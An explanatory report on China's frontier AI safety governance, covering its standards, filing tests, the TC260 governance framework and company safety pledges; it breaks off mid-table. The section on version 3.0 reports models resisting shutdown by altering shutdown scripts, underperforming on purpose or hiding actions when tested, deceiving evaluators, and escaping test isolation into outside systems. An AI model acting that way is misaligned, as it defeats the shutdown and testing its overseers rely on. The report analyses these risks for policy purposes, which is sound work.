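# China's government-led standards and company commitments on frontier AI safety

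## Law, standards and pledges: who sets AI safety rules in China

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Such a model might help someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid. It might also lead to a loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct it. Developers in several countries have responded with frontier safety frameworks, which are written policies stating which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The central part of such a policy is the risk threshold, a level of capability or risk, set in advance, at which the developer must act. For example, a company might decide that if a model can guide an untrained person through making a pathogen, it will hold the model back until stronger safeguards are ready.

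China's binding AI rules deal mostly with what AI services offered to the public may generate. The country addresses the severe risks of frontier AI mainly through documents without legal force. It still had no national AI law in early November 2026, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), a news report on the government's plan to speed up work on one. Whether a given rule is legally binding therefore depends on the kind of document it appears in.

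### Five kinds of instrument

Laws and regulations are the most binding rules. The national legislature passes laws, and the State Council (the cabinet) and its ministries issue regulations and administrative measures under them. The main issuer for AI is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online services. In July 2023, the CAC and six other authorities issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Article 21 (AGORA's English text, 2023) subjects violators to the penalties in China's cybersecurity, data and personal information laws. Where those laws don't cover a violation, regulators can warn a company or order corrections, and suspend the service if it refuses.

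A mandatory national standard, which carries the prefix GB (from the Chinese for "national standard"), is a technical specification that companies must follow. Under the Standardization Law (in English in AppInChina's *Standardization Law of the People’s Republic of China*, 2017), ministries organise the drafting and the State Council approves the standard or authorises another body to do so. Nobody may sell a product or provide a service that falls short of such a standard. A company that does so faces civil liability, a mark on its credit record, and prosecution if the violation is a crime. For AI, GB 45438-2025 specifies how providers must label AI-generated content, with marks that users can see and identifiers hidden in the file's metadata.

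Recommended national standards have the prefix GB/T. The State Council's standardization authority issues them, and the law only "encourages" their adoption, so ignoring one brings no penalty in itself. But a company must announce which standards it follows, and it is liable in civil law if its services don't meet the requirements it announced. Regulators also use recommended standards to assess compliance. For AI safety, the important one is GB/T 45654-2025, which sets basic safety requirements for generative AI services. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026) describes it as a de facto compliance benchmark for registering large models.

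Guidance from TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, ranks lower still. Besides drafting national standards, TC260 publishes documents under its own name, which are not among the kinds of standard that the Standardization Law recognises. One is its AI Safety Governance Framework (the TC260 Framework). Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a lawyers' overview from 2026, describes the framework as not legally binding. A company can disregard such guidance without penalty, though perhaps only for a while, because the guidance can later become a national standard. GB/T 45654 began as a TC260 technical document of February 2024.

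The last category is industry pledges, which companies sign through an association. Seventeen Chinese companies signed the AI Safety Commitments of the AI Industry Alliance of China (AIIA) in December 2024. A company that breaks the pledge may lose some standing with the public and officials, but the pledge does not give regulators the power to fine it.

### The institutions and their links

Two groups of institutions produce most of these documents. In the first, the CAC makes the rules for online services and TC260 supplies the technical detail. TC260 wrote its Framework under the CAC's guidance. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), whose main job is to promote the industry, heads the second group. It oversees the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank and testing body that runs the secretariat of the AIIA. The two groups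 overlap, since MIIT co-signed the Interim Measures and works with TC260 on standards.

Companies take part in the drafting too. The organisations that drafted GB/T 45654, as CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026) lists them, include Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei Cloud and MiniMax, next to a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. (CSET is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University that translates Chinese policy documents.)

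The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network of existing institutions, including CAICT and Tsinghua University, and makes no rules. It launched in February 2025 and describes itself abroad as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and other countries. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that it served mainly to represent China in international discussions. Its leaders credibly claimed government support, but its exact relationship with the government was unclear. Unlike the British and American institutes, it did not test models itself, though several of its members did.

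### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", including national security. English writers on AI tend to use "safety" for accidents and unintended behaviour, and "security" for attacks and deliberate misuse. *Anquan* also appears in the phrase "content security", which in practice means controlling what people can read and see.

GB/T 45654's Chinese drafters used the word "security" in its English title. CSET translated it as "safety" instead, because it judged that the standard deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems. The pseudonymous analyst Bit Wise, in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, kept "security" and described political censorship as the standard's bottom line. A reader could mistake the two translations for different standards on different subjects.

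The choice between "safety" and "security" in a translation can also look like a change of policy. In July 2024 a major Communist Party meeting called for oversight systems to ensure the "safety" of AI. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review by a consultancy that follows the field, noted that official translations of some earlier documents had used "security". That may reflect a real shift in emphasis. But the phrase "AI safety" in a translated Chinese document is weak evidence of concern about loss of control, and the document's list of risks is a much better guide.

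### How filing works

A public generative AI service must register and pass testing before it launches in China, a process called filing. Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires filing for services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". Officials apply that phrase to practically every chatbot or image generator open to the public, including those offered through a programming interface (API). An application that only calls a model already on file goes through a simpler registration with the local cyberspace office.

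The official texts leave out much of the procedure, which Bit Wise reconstructed in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* from policy documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers in the spring of 2024. A company typically starts with an older algorithm registration, which is largely a formality. It then tests its model and submits a self-assessment report, along with its service agreement, rules for labelling training data, list of blocked keywords and test questions. It also opens test accounts for the provincial cyberspace authority so that officials or their contractors can try the model before the public does. If they dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and they test it again, sometimes over several rounds. According to Concordia AI, both the provincial and the national authority must approve. The lawyers warned that practice kept changing, so details may differ today.

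GB/T 45654 sets minimum requirements for the tests a company runs on its own model. The developer builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions, draws at least 1,000 of them, and checks the answers by hand and by software. At least 90 percent of the answers must be free of every risk on the standard's list. Two more banks of at least 500 questions each test refusals. The model should refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it ought to decline and no more than 5 percent of those it ought to answer. The 5 percent limit keeps a developer from passing with a model that refuses everything sensitive, because the questions it must answer include some on China's political system and history. Regulators often want more than the minimum. NetEase, a technology company that sells compliance services, advised developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions and to show a refusal rate of at least 97 percent.

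Scholars have disagreed about whether all this amounts to a licence. Bit Wise quotes Angela Huyue Zhang, who reports that lawyers have seen many firms merely register their assessments with local offices. It also quotes Matt Sheehan, who holds that regulators turned registration into something like licensing by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. Bit Wise's findings on test accounts and repeated rounds support Sheehan. Chinese regulators can examine a public service before launch and keep it offline.

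By the end of 2024, 302 services had passed, 238 of them that year. By 31 October 2026, the total had reached 1,245, and another 955 applications had completed the simpler local registration, according to a notice of newly filed services from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). A pass rate cannot be calculated from these figures because the CAC publishes only successes, and a company that falls short can revise its model and try again indefinitely.

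### What the tests look for

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups, and the required number of test questions shows where its weight lies.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content against "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography, false information | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health | 50 |
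| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, disclosure of trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Privacy, defamation, harm to health | 20 |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in medicine or finance | 20 |

At least 850 questions cover political content and discrimination, and at least 280 cover everything else. The refusal tests need to cover only political content and discrimination. Much of the rest of the standard concerns training data. Developers must sample each source, drop it if more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", and obtain consent to use personal information.

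The standard's list of risks does not mention help with biological, chemical or cyber weapons, or loss of control. A question about explosives could fall under terrorism or harm to health, but the standard does not require anyone to ask it. TC260 had gone a little further in its technical document of February 2024, telling developers to pay attention to long-term risks such as deception of humans, self-replication, and the creation of malware or of biological and chemical weapons, but it did not explain how. Bit Wise found that the draft national standard of May 2024 dropped this passage. The final list of risks also omits those dangers.

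The method is also limited. Bit Wise pointed out that the draft relied on plain questions and answers and did not require red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model behave harmfully). The final standard still tests output with question banks, though it does require developers to check for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour) and monitor for malicious inputs. Officials may test for more in their own trials, whose details are not public. The industry insiders Bit Wise consulted all expected those trials to prioritise content too.

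### The Cybersecurity Law revision

The legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, adding an article on AI that took effect on 1 January 2026. The new Article 20 directs the state to support basic research, algorithms, training data and computing power, improve ethical rules, and strengthen risk monitoring and assessment. It gives developers no new duties. CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2025) describes the AI additions as language about state support, and Legal 500 likewise finds no detailed compliance obligations in them.

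The higher fines matter more to companies. The maximum for an ordinary network operator that neglects its cybersecurity duties rose from 100,000 yuan to 2 million (about $286,000) where the consequences are grave, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026), a note on the amendment. Operators of critical infrastructure can now be fined up to 10 million yuan. These fines enforce duties that already existed. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) treats the existing requirements for assessment and monitoring as a foundation that China could extend to more severe threats. Extending them would require further rules.

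### Three cases

Nearly everything described so far applies to a public chatbot in China. Its provider must file, which in practice means meeting GB/T 45654, and must label the output as GB 45438 requires. The data and cybersecurity laws also apply. Regulators do enforce these rules. In April 2026, the CAC began a national campaign whose targets included services that had skipped filing.

A company that trains a powerful model and lets only its own staff use it falls outside the Interim Measures, because Article 2 exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. The company need not file, and no official tests the model. The drafters chose this deliberately, or at least knowingly, since the earlier draft covered anyone who "develops and uses" such products to serve the public, and the final text, as PwC's *China’s Interim Measures for the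 Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) noted, removed "develops". General data and cybersecurity law still applies, and so, it seems, do the ethics review measures in force since March 2026, which *Boiling the Frog* (2026) describes as applying broadly to AI systems and models. Under those measures, a committee set up by the company reviews most projects, though outside experts may have to examine certain high-risk ones, such as highly autonomous systems in safety-critical settings. The exemption leaves a large gap for frontier risks, because a model can escape its developer's control or be stolen before any public launch.

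Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, raise a different problem. Suppose a Chinese company publishes one and a user in Brazil downloads it. The Interim Measures govern services to the public in mainland China, so they give Chinese regulators no control over that copy. The developer may well have filed a chatbot built on the same model in China, but the Brazilian user's copy comes without the keyword filters or monitoring staff that GB/T 45654 requires of a service, and the user can retrain it to remove its refusals. If someone offers the altered model to the mainland public, the Measures apply again: a provider in China must file, and the CAC can have a non-compliant foreign service blocked. The AIIA's signatories have voluntarily promised "appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives".

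## What the national AI Safety Governance Framework says

TC260 has published an edition of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024, during China's national cybersecurity week. The current edition, version 3.0, came out on 14 September 2026. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official release notice, lists the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology centre among the drafters. Companies also contribute, and *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment analysis, notes that Alibaba and Huawei appear in the 2025 edition's acknowledgments.

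In all three versions, TC260 sorts the risks into classes and matches technical countermeasures to them. It then adds governance measures for the authorities and industry, and practical guidance for those who develop, provide or use AI.

In version 2.0, TC260 warned that terrorists might obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks things up in outside documents before it answers. One of its countermeasures was to exclude sensitive material in those fields from the training data. That would help limit what a model memorises, but would do little to stop it from retrieving the same material from outside documents.

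### What each version added

Version 1.0 of the framework, dated 9 September 2024, divided risks into inherent risks, which come from flaws in models, data and systems, and application risks, which come from how people use them. Among the ethical risks, TC260 included the possibility that AI might one day acquire resources by itself, copy itself, seek power and try to take control from humans. The English text, *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), comes from SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards.

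Version 1.0 also proposed registering AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities reach "a certain threshold", along with systems used in particular industries. Their owners would have to protect them at every stage from design to maintenance. The threshold resembles the risk thresholds in frontier safety frameworks, but TC260 gave no figure for it, and reaching it would lead to registration and safeguards rather than a halt.

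Version 2.0, dated 15 September 2025, kept the structure but divided the risk classes more finely, as SESEC noted. It also added a third class, derivative risks, for effects on society at large. Sheehan and Singer counted nearly thirty risks in total, some new and others only described in more detail. For instance, version 1.0 had already mentioned that AI could help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, and version 2.0 described how the knowledge might reach them. On jobs, TC260 replaced a vague remark about changing views of employment with a forecast that demand for traditional labour would fall significantly.

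The treatment of open-weight models was a bigger change, because Chinese companies publish so many of them. Sheehan and Singer call it the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of these models. TC260 said that a defect in a base model spreads to everything others build on it, and that criminals could train "malicious models" more easily. As a countermeasure, it proposed only that the assessment of defects that spread this way "should be strengthened", which Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying.

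Version 2.0 also introduced risk grading and a principle on preventing loss of control. An appendix called for humans to make the final decisions at critical stages, and TC260 suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Hong Yanqing, a Beijing Institute of Technology professor who wrote an official explainer, considered the attention to extreme risks one of the most important updates.

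Version 3.0 turns to AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions, and to embodied AI, meaning robots, vehicles and other machines that AI controls. A new appendix on managing agent risk is about three times as long as the one on grading.

### The principles of version 3.0

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) opens its chapter on principles by calling the promotion of AI innovation the "first priority". The same sentence makes preventing risk the "starting point and end goal" and gives development and safety equal weight. This wording goes back to version 1.0. Taken literally, the three statements are hard to reconcile, and they could support either a permissive or a strict policy. Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that China gave development more weight than safety in both rhetoric and practice.

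Five principles follow:

1. Regulators should be tolerant of new technology and leave room for mistakes, for example through sandboxes, where companies try things out under supervision. They should act promptly against risks to the public, national security or human survival.
2. They should grade risks, match measures to the grade, and keep adjusting both as the technology changes.
3. Technical measures and management should work together, with separate responsibilities for developers, service providers and users.
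4. Countries should cooperate on rules and standards, through bodies such as the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed.
5. AI applications should be trustworthy, and AI should always remain under human control. TC260 singles out agents whose behaviour escapes control as a prominent risk.

The first principle shows most clearly how TC260 wants to handle new products. A company would ideally try an untested agent in a sandbox, where officials can watch it and mistakes do limited damage. This approach works better for a faulty shopping assistant than for a model that can break out of its test environment.

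### Models that resist control

Version 3.0 lists unexpected behaviour among the inherent risks of models, alongside hallucination (inventing facts). According to TC260, a model pursuing a goal may obtain system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, bypass safety measures, deceive its evaluators, or refuse instructions. In version 1.0, two years earlier, TC260 treated the loss of human control as a future ethical problem. It now treats some of the behaviour that could lead to that loss as a defect of existing models.

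A box in the text describes three kinds of incident:

- Some models that users had told to shut down kept working, and altered or disabled the shutdown script to do so.
- Others recognised that they were in a test, then performed worse on purpose or concealed what they had done to get a more favourable result.
- Models trying to raise their test scores used flaws in the test environment to escape isolation and break into real outside systems.

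TC260 takes these cases from industry reports and names neither the models nor the companies, so the box adds no new evidence that such things happen, but it does show that the committee takes them seriously. TC260 concludes that the cases raise doubts about whether people can interrupt a model and whether safety tests still work. The second doubt affects any policy that depends on testing, because a model could score low on a dangerous-capability test by detecting the test and hiding its abilities.

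In the preface, TC260 also warns that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, and that its pace and direction might go beyond what humans can foresee and control.

In the section on cyberattacks, TC260 warns that an agent given an ordinary, legitimate task might decide on its own that breaking into a system is the best way to complete it. TC260 adds that in severe cases, such an attack could cause widespread damage without warning. AI also makes deliberate attacks easier, because someone with little skill can now give the instructions in plain language.

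Most of the other agent risks are more mundane. An attacker might steal an agent's credentials, tamper with a tool it calls, or plant false information in its memory. In a robot, a hallucinating model or a fooled sensor could injure a patient or stop a production line, and a fault in one machine could spread through a whole fleet of warehouse robots or drones.

TC260 criticises both closed and open-weight releases. The developer of a closed model designs its safeguards alone, and outsiders can hardly audit them. Users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, and the developer cannot repair every copy.

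The catalogue also includes export controls. TC260 accuses "certain countries" of cutting off supplies of chips, software and services, and lists this under supply-chain safety. The word "safety" in the title, like *anquan* in general, covers much more than dangerous models.

### Xi Jinping's speech

On 17 July 2026, two months before version 3.0 appeared, Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He asked four questions, beginning with "How to get along with thinking machines?" (Xi 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping*), and then made four observations. The second was that AI must be secure, controllable and always under human control, as summarised in *Xi Offers Four Observations on AI Development, Governance* (Qi 2026). He used the same observation to oppose "overstretching" the concept of national security, a complaint China often directs at American trade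 restrictions.

Analysts disagree about how significant this is. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that has long warned about AI escaping human control, is hopeful. Its memo *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Xi's call to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" as a sign that China wants to coordinate with other countries. But the memo collects statements that support this view, so it is not a balanced sample of Chinese policy.

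*Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a DigiChina forum of China specialists at Stanford, is more cautious. One contribution calls the speech Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. He had raised loss of control at a Politburo study session in January, but only for future technologies in general. The contribution also notes that Chinese officials use "controllability" to mean several things, including political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology. It finds no clear sign that China's leaders worry about alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend.

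Earlier evidence also suggests that official opinion was unsettled. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, recorded in May 2026, thought the government had opened AI safety for discussion but had not made up its mind. Some months earlier, a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that very advanced AI could escape control but ranked the problem as a medium-to-low priority because it considered it unlikely in the near term, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*.

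Xi's speech clearly influenced version 3.0, whatever he meant by it. The preface presents the new edition as part of the effort to answer his four questions. The fifth principle repeats, nearly word for word, his call for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control. Officials who want to work on loss of control can now cite both the president and the national standards committee in support.

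### Grading a risk

The second principle grades risk by application scenario, level of intelligence and scale of use. Suppose a hospital group starts by using an AI model in one ward to draft notes on drug interactions, and a pharmacist checks every note. The scenario is sensitive because a mistake could harm a patient, but the overall risk is modest because the model makes no decisions and few people depend on it.

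Now the hospital turns the model into an agent that sets the doses on infusion pumps without asking anyone. The scenario is the same, but the level of intelligence is higher, if that term includes how much a system does by itself. The group then installs the agent in 500 hospitals, where one faulty update could harm patients in all of them on the same day. The risk is now high on every factor, and the regulator should respond with stricter measures, such as testing each update and keeping a nurse able to override the pump. The same agent planning lunch menus in those hospitals would rank high on intelligence and scale but low on scenario.

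The three factors put these cases in a sensible order, but they don't set the boundaries between grades. TC260 introduced the same factors in version 2.0 and asked each sector's regulators to adapt them. In the hospital example, health officials would have to decide what counts as a large scale or a high level of intelligence. Sheehan and Singer found the version 2.0 system "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic".

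The grading method suits applications better than frontier models. For example, a developer might have 200 employees use its most capable model for research before any release. The model would get the highest rating for level of intelligence, but its tiny scale and a scenario that looks like ordinary office work would lower the grade. Yet it could do enormous damage if it escaped or sabotaged the research. A regulator could correct for this by letting a very high level of intelligence decide the grade alone. Otherwise the grading would have much the same gap as the Interim Measures, which exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public.

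### How far it is a frontier safety standard

Version 3.0 covers many of the same risks as frontier safety frameworks, including cyberattacks, deceptive models and loss of control, but it is far less specific about what a developer must do. Its principles and its entries on model behaviour set no capability level or test score at which anyone must act. TC260 says it will "actively study" shared rules for catastrophic AI risks, which suggests those rules do not exist yet.

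The guidance leaves most decisions about testing to the developer. Version 1.0 advised developers to test for safety regularly, define the goals and scope beforehand, use both manual and automated methods, and write a detailed report with plans for improvement. A company could follow this advice with a good testing programme or with a few easy tests, because that passage named no dangerous capabilities to test for and set no pass mark. The framework is also non-binding, so unlike the filing system, it cannot make tests a condition of release.

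The framework is also vague about when a model is too dangerous to release or train further. The circuit breakers in version 2.0 would shut down a system that is already running, so they don't help a developer make that decision. They would be useful if an agent started deleting a company's files, but a model that rewrites its shutdown script might disable them too.

Version 3.0 specifies prohibited acts in downloading and using open-weight models, according to the interviewer in a state television interview that 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) reproduces in Chinese. Those prohibitions apply to people who already have the model and don't specify which models a developer should keep closed.

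### From guidance to standards

The expert in that interview was Wen Yuheng, an associate professor of AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law. In the English version, China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen says version 3.0 is not mandatory but "serves as a benchmark" that regulators may follow when they oversee AI products. The original Chinese word is closer to "yardstick". Wen adds that companies can also win users' trust by following it.

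Wen is an academic describing what regulators could do, and gives no example of a regulator measuring a company against the framework. But the suggestion is plausible, because officials have so much discretion in the filing process. An official who wanted to ask how a company stops its agents from exceeding their permissions could take the questions from version 3.0. The company would have good reason to answer, whether or not the framework binds it.

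Sheehan and Singer read version 2.0 as a roadmap, written mainly for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers, and expect its influence to come through later standards. Within four months of version 1.0, TC260 had drafted a plan of the standards needed to carry it out, and some of those, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force by the time version 2.0 appeared. TC260 released version 2.0 at a domestic cybersecurity event, a week before a United Nations meeting where China presented a different AI initiative. However, it also issued an official English translation and referred to China's global governance initiative, which suggests a foreign audience too.

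Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* explains the yearly updates differently, as a way for the CAC to keep its influence over AI policy. Both explanations can be true, since an agency that wants to stay influential has good reason to turn its guidance into standards.

Events since version 2.0 mostly support reading the framework as a roadmap. Ten days after publishing it, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading risks, and a draft for AI applications followed in July 2026. This doesn't prove that the framework led to the standard, since TC260 writes both and may use the framework to announce work it has already planned. Either way, the framework can help companies guess what the next standard will cover.

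The follow-up has been much weaker on frontier risks. TC260's September 2025 guidelines on responding to AI emergencies mention them only briefly, according to AI Safety in China. In July 2026, the authorities began building a safety benchmark, a common set of tests for large models, with MIIT's backing. The concerns reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) are data leaks and hallucinations. These are real problems for users, but they don't involve a model helping to build weapons or resisting shutdown.

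This may change for agents. TC260 made agent safety one of six priorities for AI safety standards in its 2026 work plan. A later report proposed eight standards on the subject, six of them for the next one to two years, starting with a basic security framework. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* found that the report dealt mainly with near-term problems such as leaked data, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another. The report also included limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene. One of the six standards proposed for the next one to two years would cover agent testing, and TC260 could use it to require checks for the behaviour described in version 3.0, such as disabling a shutdown script or underperforming on purpose.

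## What Chinese companies have promised, and whether they do it

Chinese developers have made their safety promises mainly in two documents. Three companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul Commitments), which the British and South Korean governments announced at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. Seventeen, including those three, signed the AIIA Commitments that December. The documents overlap a good deal, but only the Seoul Commitments require a company to decide in advance when a model would be too dangerous to build or release.

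### The Seoul Commitments

Companies that sign the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) agree to assess the risks of their frontier models throughout the models' lives, including before deployment and, where appropriate, before and during training. They also agree to set thresholds for severe risks and work out what to do if a model reaches one. If no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold, the company must not develop or deploy the model at all. Each company also had to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

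Sixteen companies signed at first, of which Zhipu (also called Z.ai) was the only Chinese one. Two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit (MLex, 2025). Nvidia and the American start-up Magic joined with them, bringing the total to 20. The UK government had added no other companies by June 2026, so Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent were still not signatories.

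### The AIIA Commitments

The AIIA, the state-backed industry alliance, launched its own pledge on 24 December 2024. The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) has six articles:

1. **Safety teams and risk management.** The company puts a named leader and a specialist team in charge of safety. It defines "realistic" risk baselines, manages risks throughout development and deployment, and takes appropriate precautions with open-source releases.
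2. **Testing.** It red-teams each model before releasing or updating it. For large models, it concentrates on general reasoning and on fields such as healthcare, finance and law.
3. **Data.** It looks for poisoned training data, encrypts operational data and controls who can see it.
4. **Infrastructure.** It monitors its hardware and software, stages simulated break-ins and prepares a response to security incidents.
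5. **Transparency.** It discloses its safety measures and tells the public what a model can do, where it falls short and what risks it carries.
6. **Frontier research.** It studies the risks of new applications such as agents and embodied AI, including "uncontrollable elements", and shares what it finds.

The original 17 signatories include most of the large Chinese developers. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, Ant Group, the security company 360 and Volcano Engine (ByteDance's cloud business) signed. So did four makers of large language models (DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI) and four older AI companies (iFlytek, Megvii, SenseTime and Fourth Paradigm). The other two were China Mobile and China Telecom's AI subsidiary. Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, was not an original signatory.

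The pledge goes further on red-teaming than Chinese regulation does. Zhang Linghan, a law professor who studies AI governance, said in an interview that the rules for frontier AI rely mainly on researchers behaving ethically and reporting problems to the government in time (summarised in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*).

### How close the two pledges are

| Subject | Seoul Commitments | AIIA Commitments |
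|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for safety | Accountable governance structures | A named leader and a specialist team |
| Red-teaming | For severe and novel threats, by insiders and outsiders | Before each release or update, with a focus on reasoning and professional uses |
| Transparency | Public reports on capabilities and limitations | Disclosure of safety measures, capabilities, limitations and risks |
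| Data and infrastructure | Protection of unreleased model weights | Detailed promises on data poisoning, encryption, break-in tests and incident response |
| Open-source releases | No specific promise | "Appropriate" safety measures |
| Threshold for severe risks | Required | None, though companies define their own "risk baselines" |
| Promise to halt | No development or deployment if risks stay above a threshold | None |
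| Published safety framework | Required | None |

A month after the AIIA launch, Singer argued in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) that the two pledges were strikingly similar. He thought the Seoul text had directly inspired the Chinese one, which is plausible given their parallels on safety teams, red-teaming and transparency. But he also described both as promising red-teaming for severe threats, and the AIIA's testing article doesn't mention such threats. A company could fulfil that article by checking whether its model gives sound medical and legal advice.

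Singer himself acknowledged that the biggest difference is that the Seoul Commitments centre on red lines for frontier risks, while the AIIA's text has none. He suggested that the Chinese government wants AI to boost the economy, and that red lines might look too restrictive so soon after its crackdown on technology companies. His claim of convergence therefore holds for how a company organises its safety work, but not for when it must stop developing or deploying a model.

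The "risk baselines" come closest to a threshold, but the AIIA lets each company decide what they contain and sets no consequence for crossing them. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance in industry, cites Alibaba as its Chinese example of setting such limits. Alibaba specifies compliance points for personal information, content, model safety and intellectual property. For frontier risks, CAICT advises companies to define how much risk they will accept, and cites OpenAI as its example.

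A company might find that its new model can help an amateur make a pathogen, and that none of its safeguards reliably prevent this. If it had set a threshold at that level under the Seoul Commitments, it would have to withhold the model. Under the AIIA Commitments, it could publish the test result, warn users in the service agreement and release the model anyway without breaking any specific promise, although that would be a strange way to interpret a safety pledge.

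Singer still gives one reason to take the AIIA's version seriously. Recommendations and an industry pledge that the alliance's working groups wrote in 2019 and 2020 became a basis for China's binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If that happens again, the AIIA Commitments could matter more as a draft of future regulation than as a promise.

### Later versions

CAICT and other members of CnAISDA, the network that represents China abroad on AI safety, released an expanded version of the earlier commitments at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) has seven articles, and the first five are almost unchanged. The sixth adds a promise to assess how people might misuse AI in frontier fields and to prevent misuse in high-risk scenarios. The seventh, which is new, covers international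 cooperation, including sharing experience in identifying and reducing risks, as well as public education and narrowing the global gap in access to AI.

The revision moved the framework closer to the Seoul commitments on misuse but slightly further from them on loss of control. It dropped the promise to study "uncontrollable elements" in agents and embodied AI, the only passage in the 2024 text that came near to addressing loss of control. The framework still has no threshold for severe risks, no promise to halt and no duty to publish a safety framework.

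Accounts of who signed it conflict. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes DeepSeek as conspicuously absent from this second round, while *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* reports that five companies outside the original 17 signed the updated text. CAICT's documents suggest that the five joined the December 2024 commitments instead. Its announcement of the framework names the institutions that released it but no company that signed it, and its January 2026 report counts 22 signatories to the December 2024 commitments, five more than at the start.

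Most likely, then, the five newcomers joined the original pledge, and there was no separate signing of the July framework for DeepSeek to miss. CAICT did say it would carry out the framework with "signatory companies", so it may consider companies that signed the original pledge to be covered by the new version too.

Thirteen companies signed a further set of commitments, on AI agent safety, in early February 2026. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* mentions them as part of the AIIA's work on agents. That work grew when OpenClaw, an open-source agent, spread rapidly through Chinese companies and local governments. The alliance then began collecting good practices from cloud providers and testing their security. In March it advised organisations to monitor agents in real time and shut down any that behaved abnormally.

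### What the companies told CAICT

CAICT asked signatories of the 2024 pledge to report by 15 March 2025 on how they were carrying it out, including the structure of their safety teams and the datasets they used for safety tests. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), CAICT also encouraged them to share their risk evaluation methods and referred them to the frontier safety frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic.

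In July 2025, 18 companies published 43 examples of what they were doing to carry out the pledge. CAICT reports that these covered team structures, risk management plans, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency response. The disclosures show that many signatories did more than sign the pledge. However, the companies averaged only about 2.4 examples each, and the pledge has six articles.

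The companies also chose what to report. CAICT writes that testing and third-party cooperation could in future ensure that disclosures are true and the measures work, which implies that nobody had yet checked either systematically.

Other examples in CAICT's report are specific enough to be useful, though most concern ordinary security. iFlytek audits its training platform's code and tries to break into the platform. Tencent has built a tool that scans 30 kinds of AI component for weaknesses. China Mobile has issued internal guidance on the risks of AI infrastructure and services. These measures could help prevent the theft of a dangerous model, but they don't show whether a model is dangerous.

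### CAICT's tests of 15 models

CAICT has also tested models itself. In July 2025 it published safety ratings for 15 models: nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu's GLM family and two from DeepSeek. ChinAI gives the results:

| Rating | Models |
|---|---|
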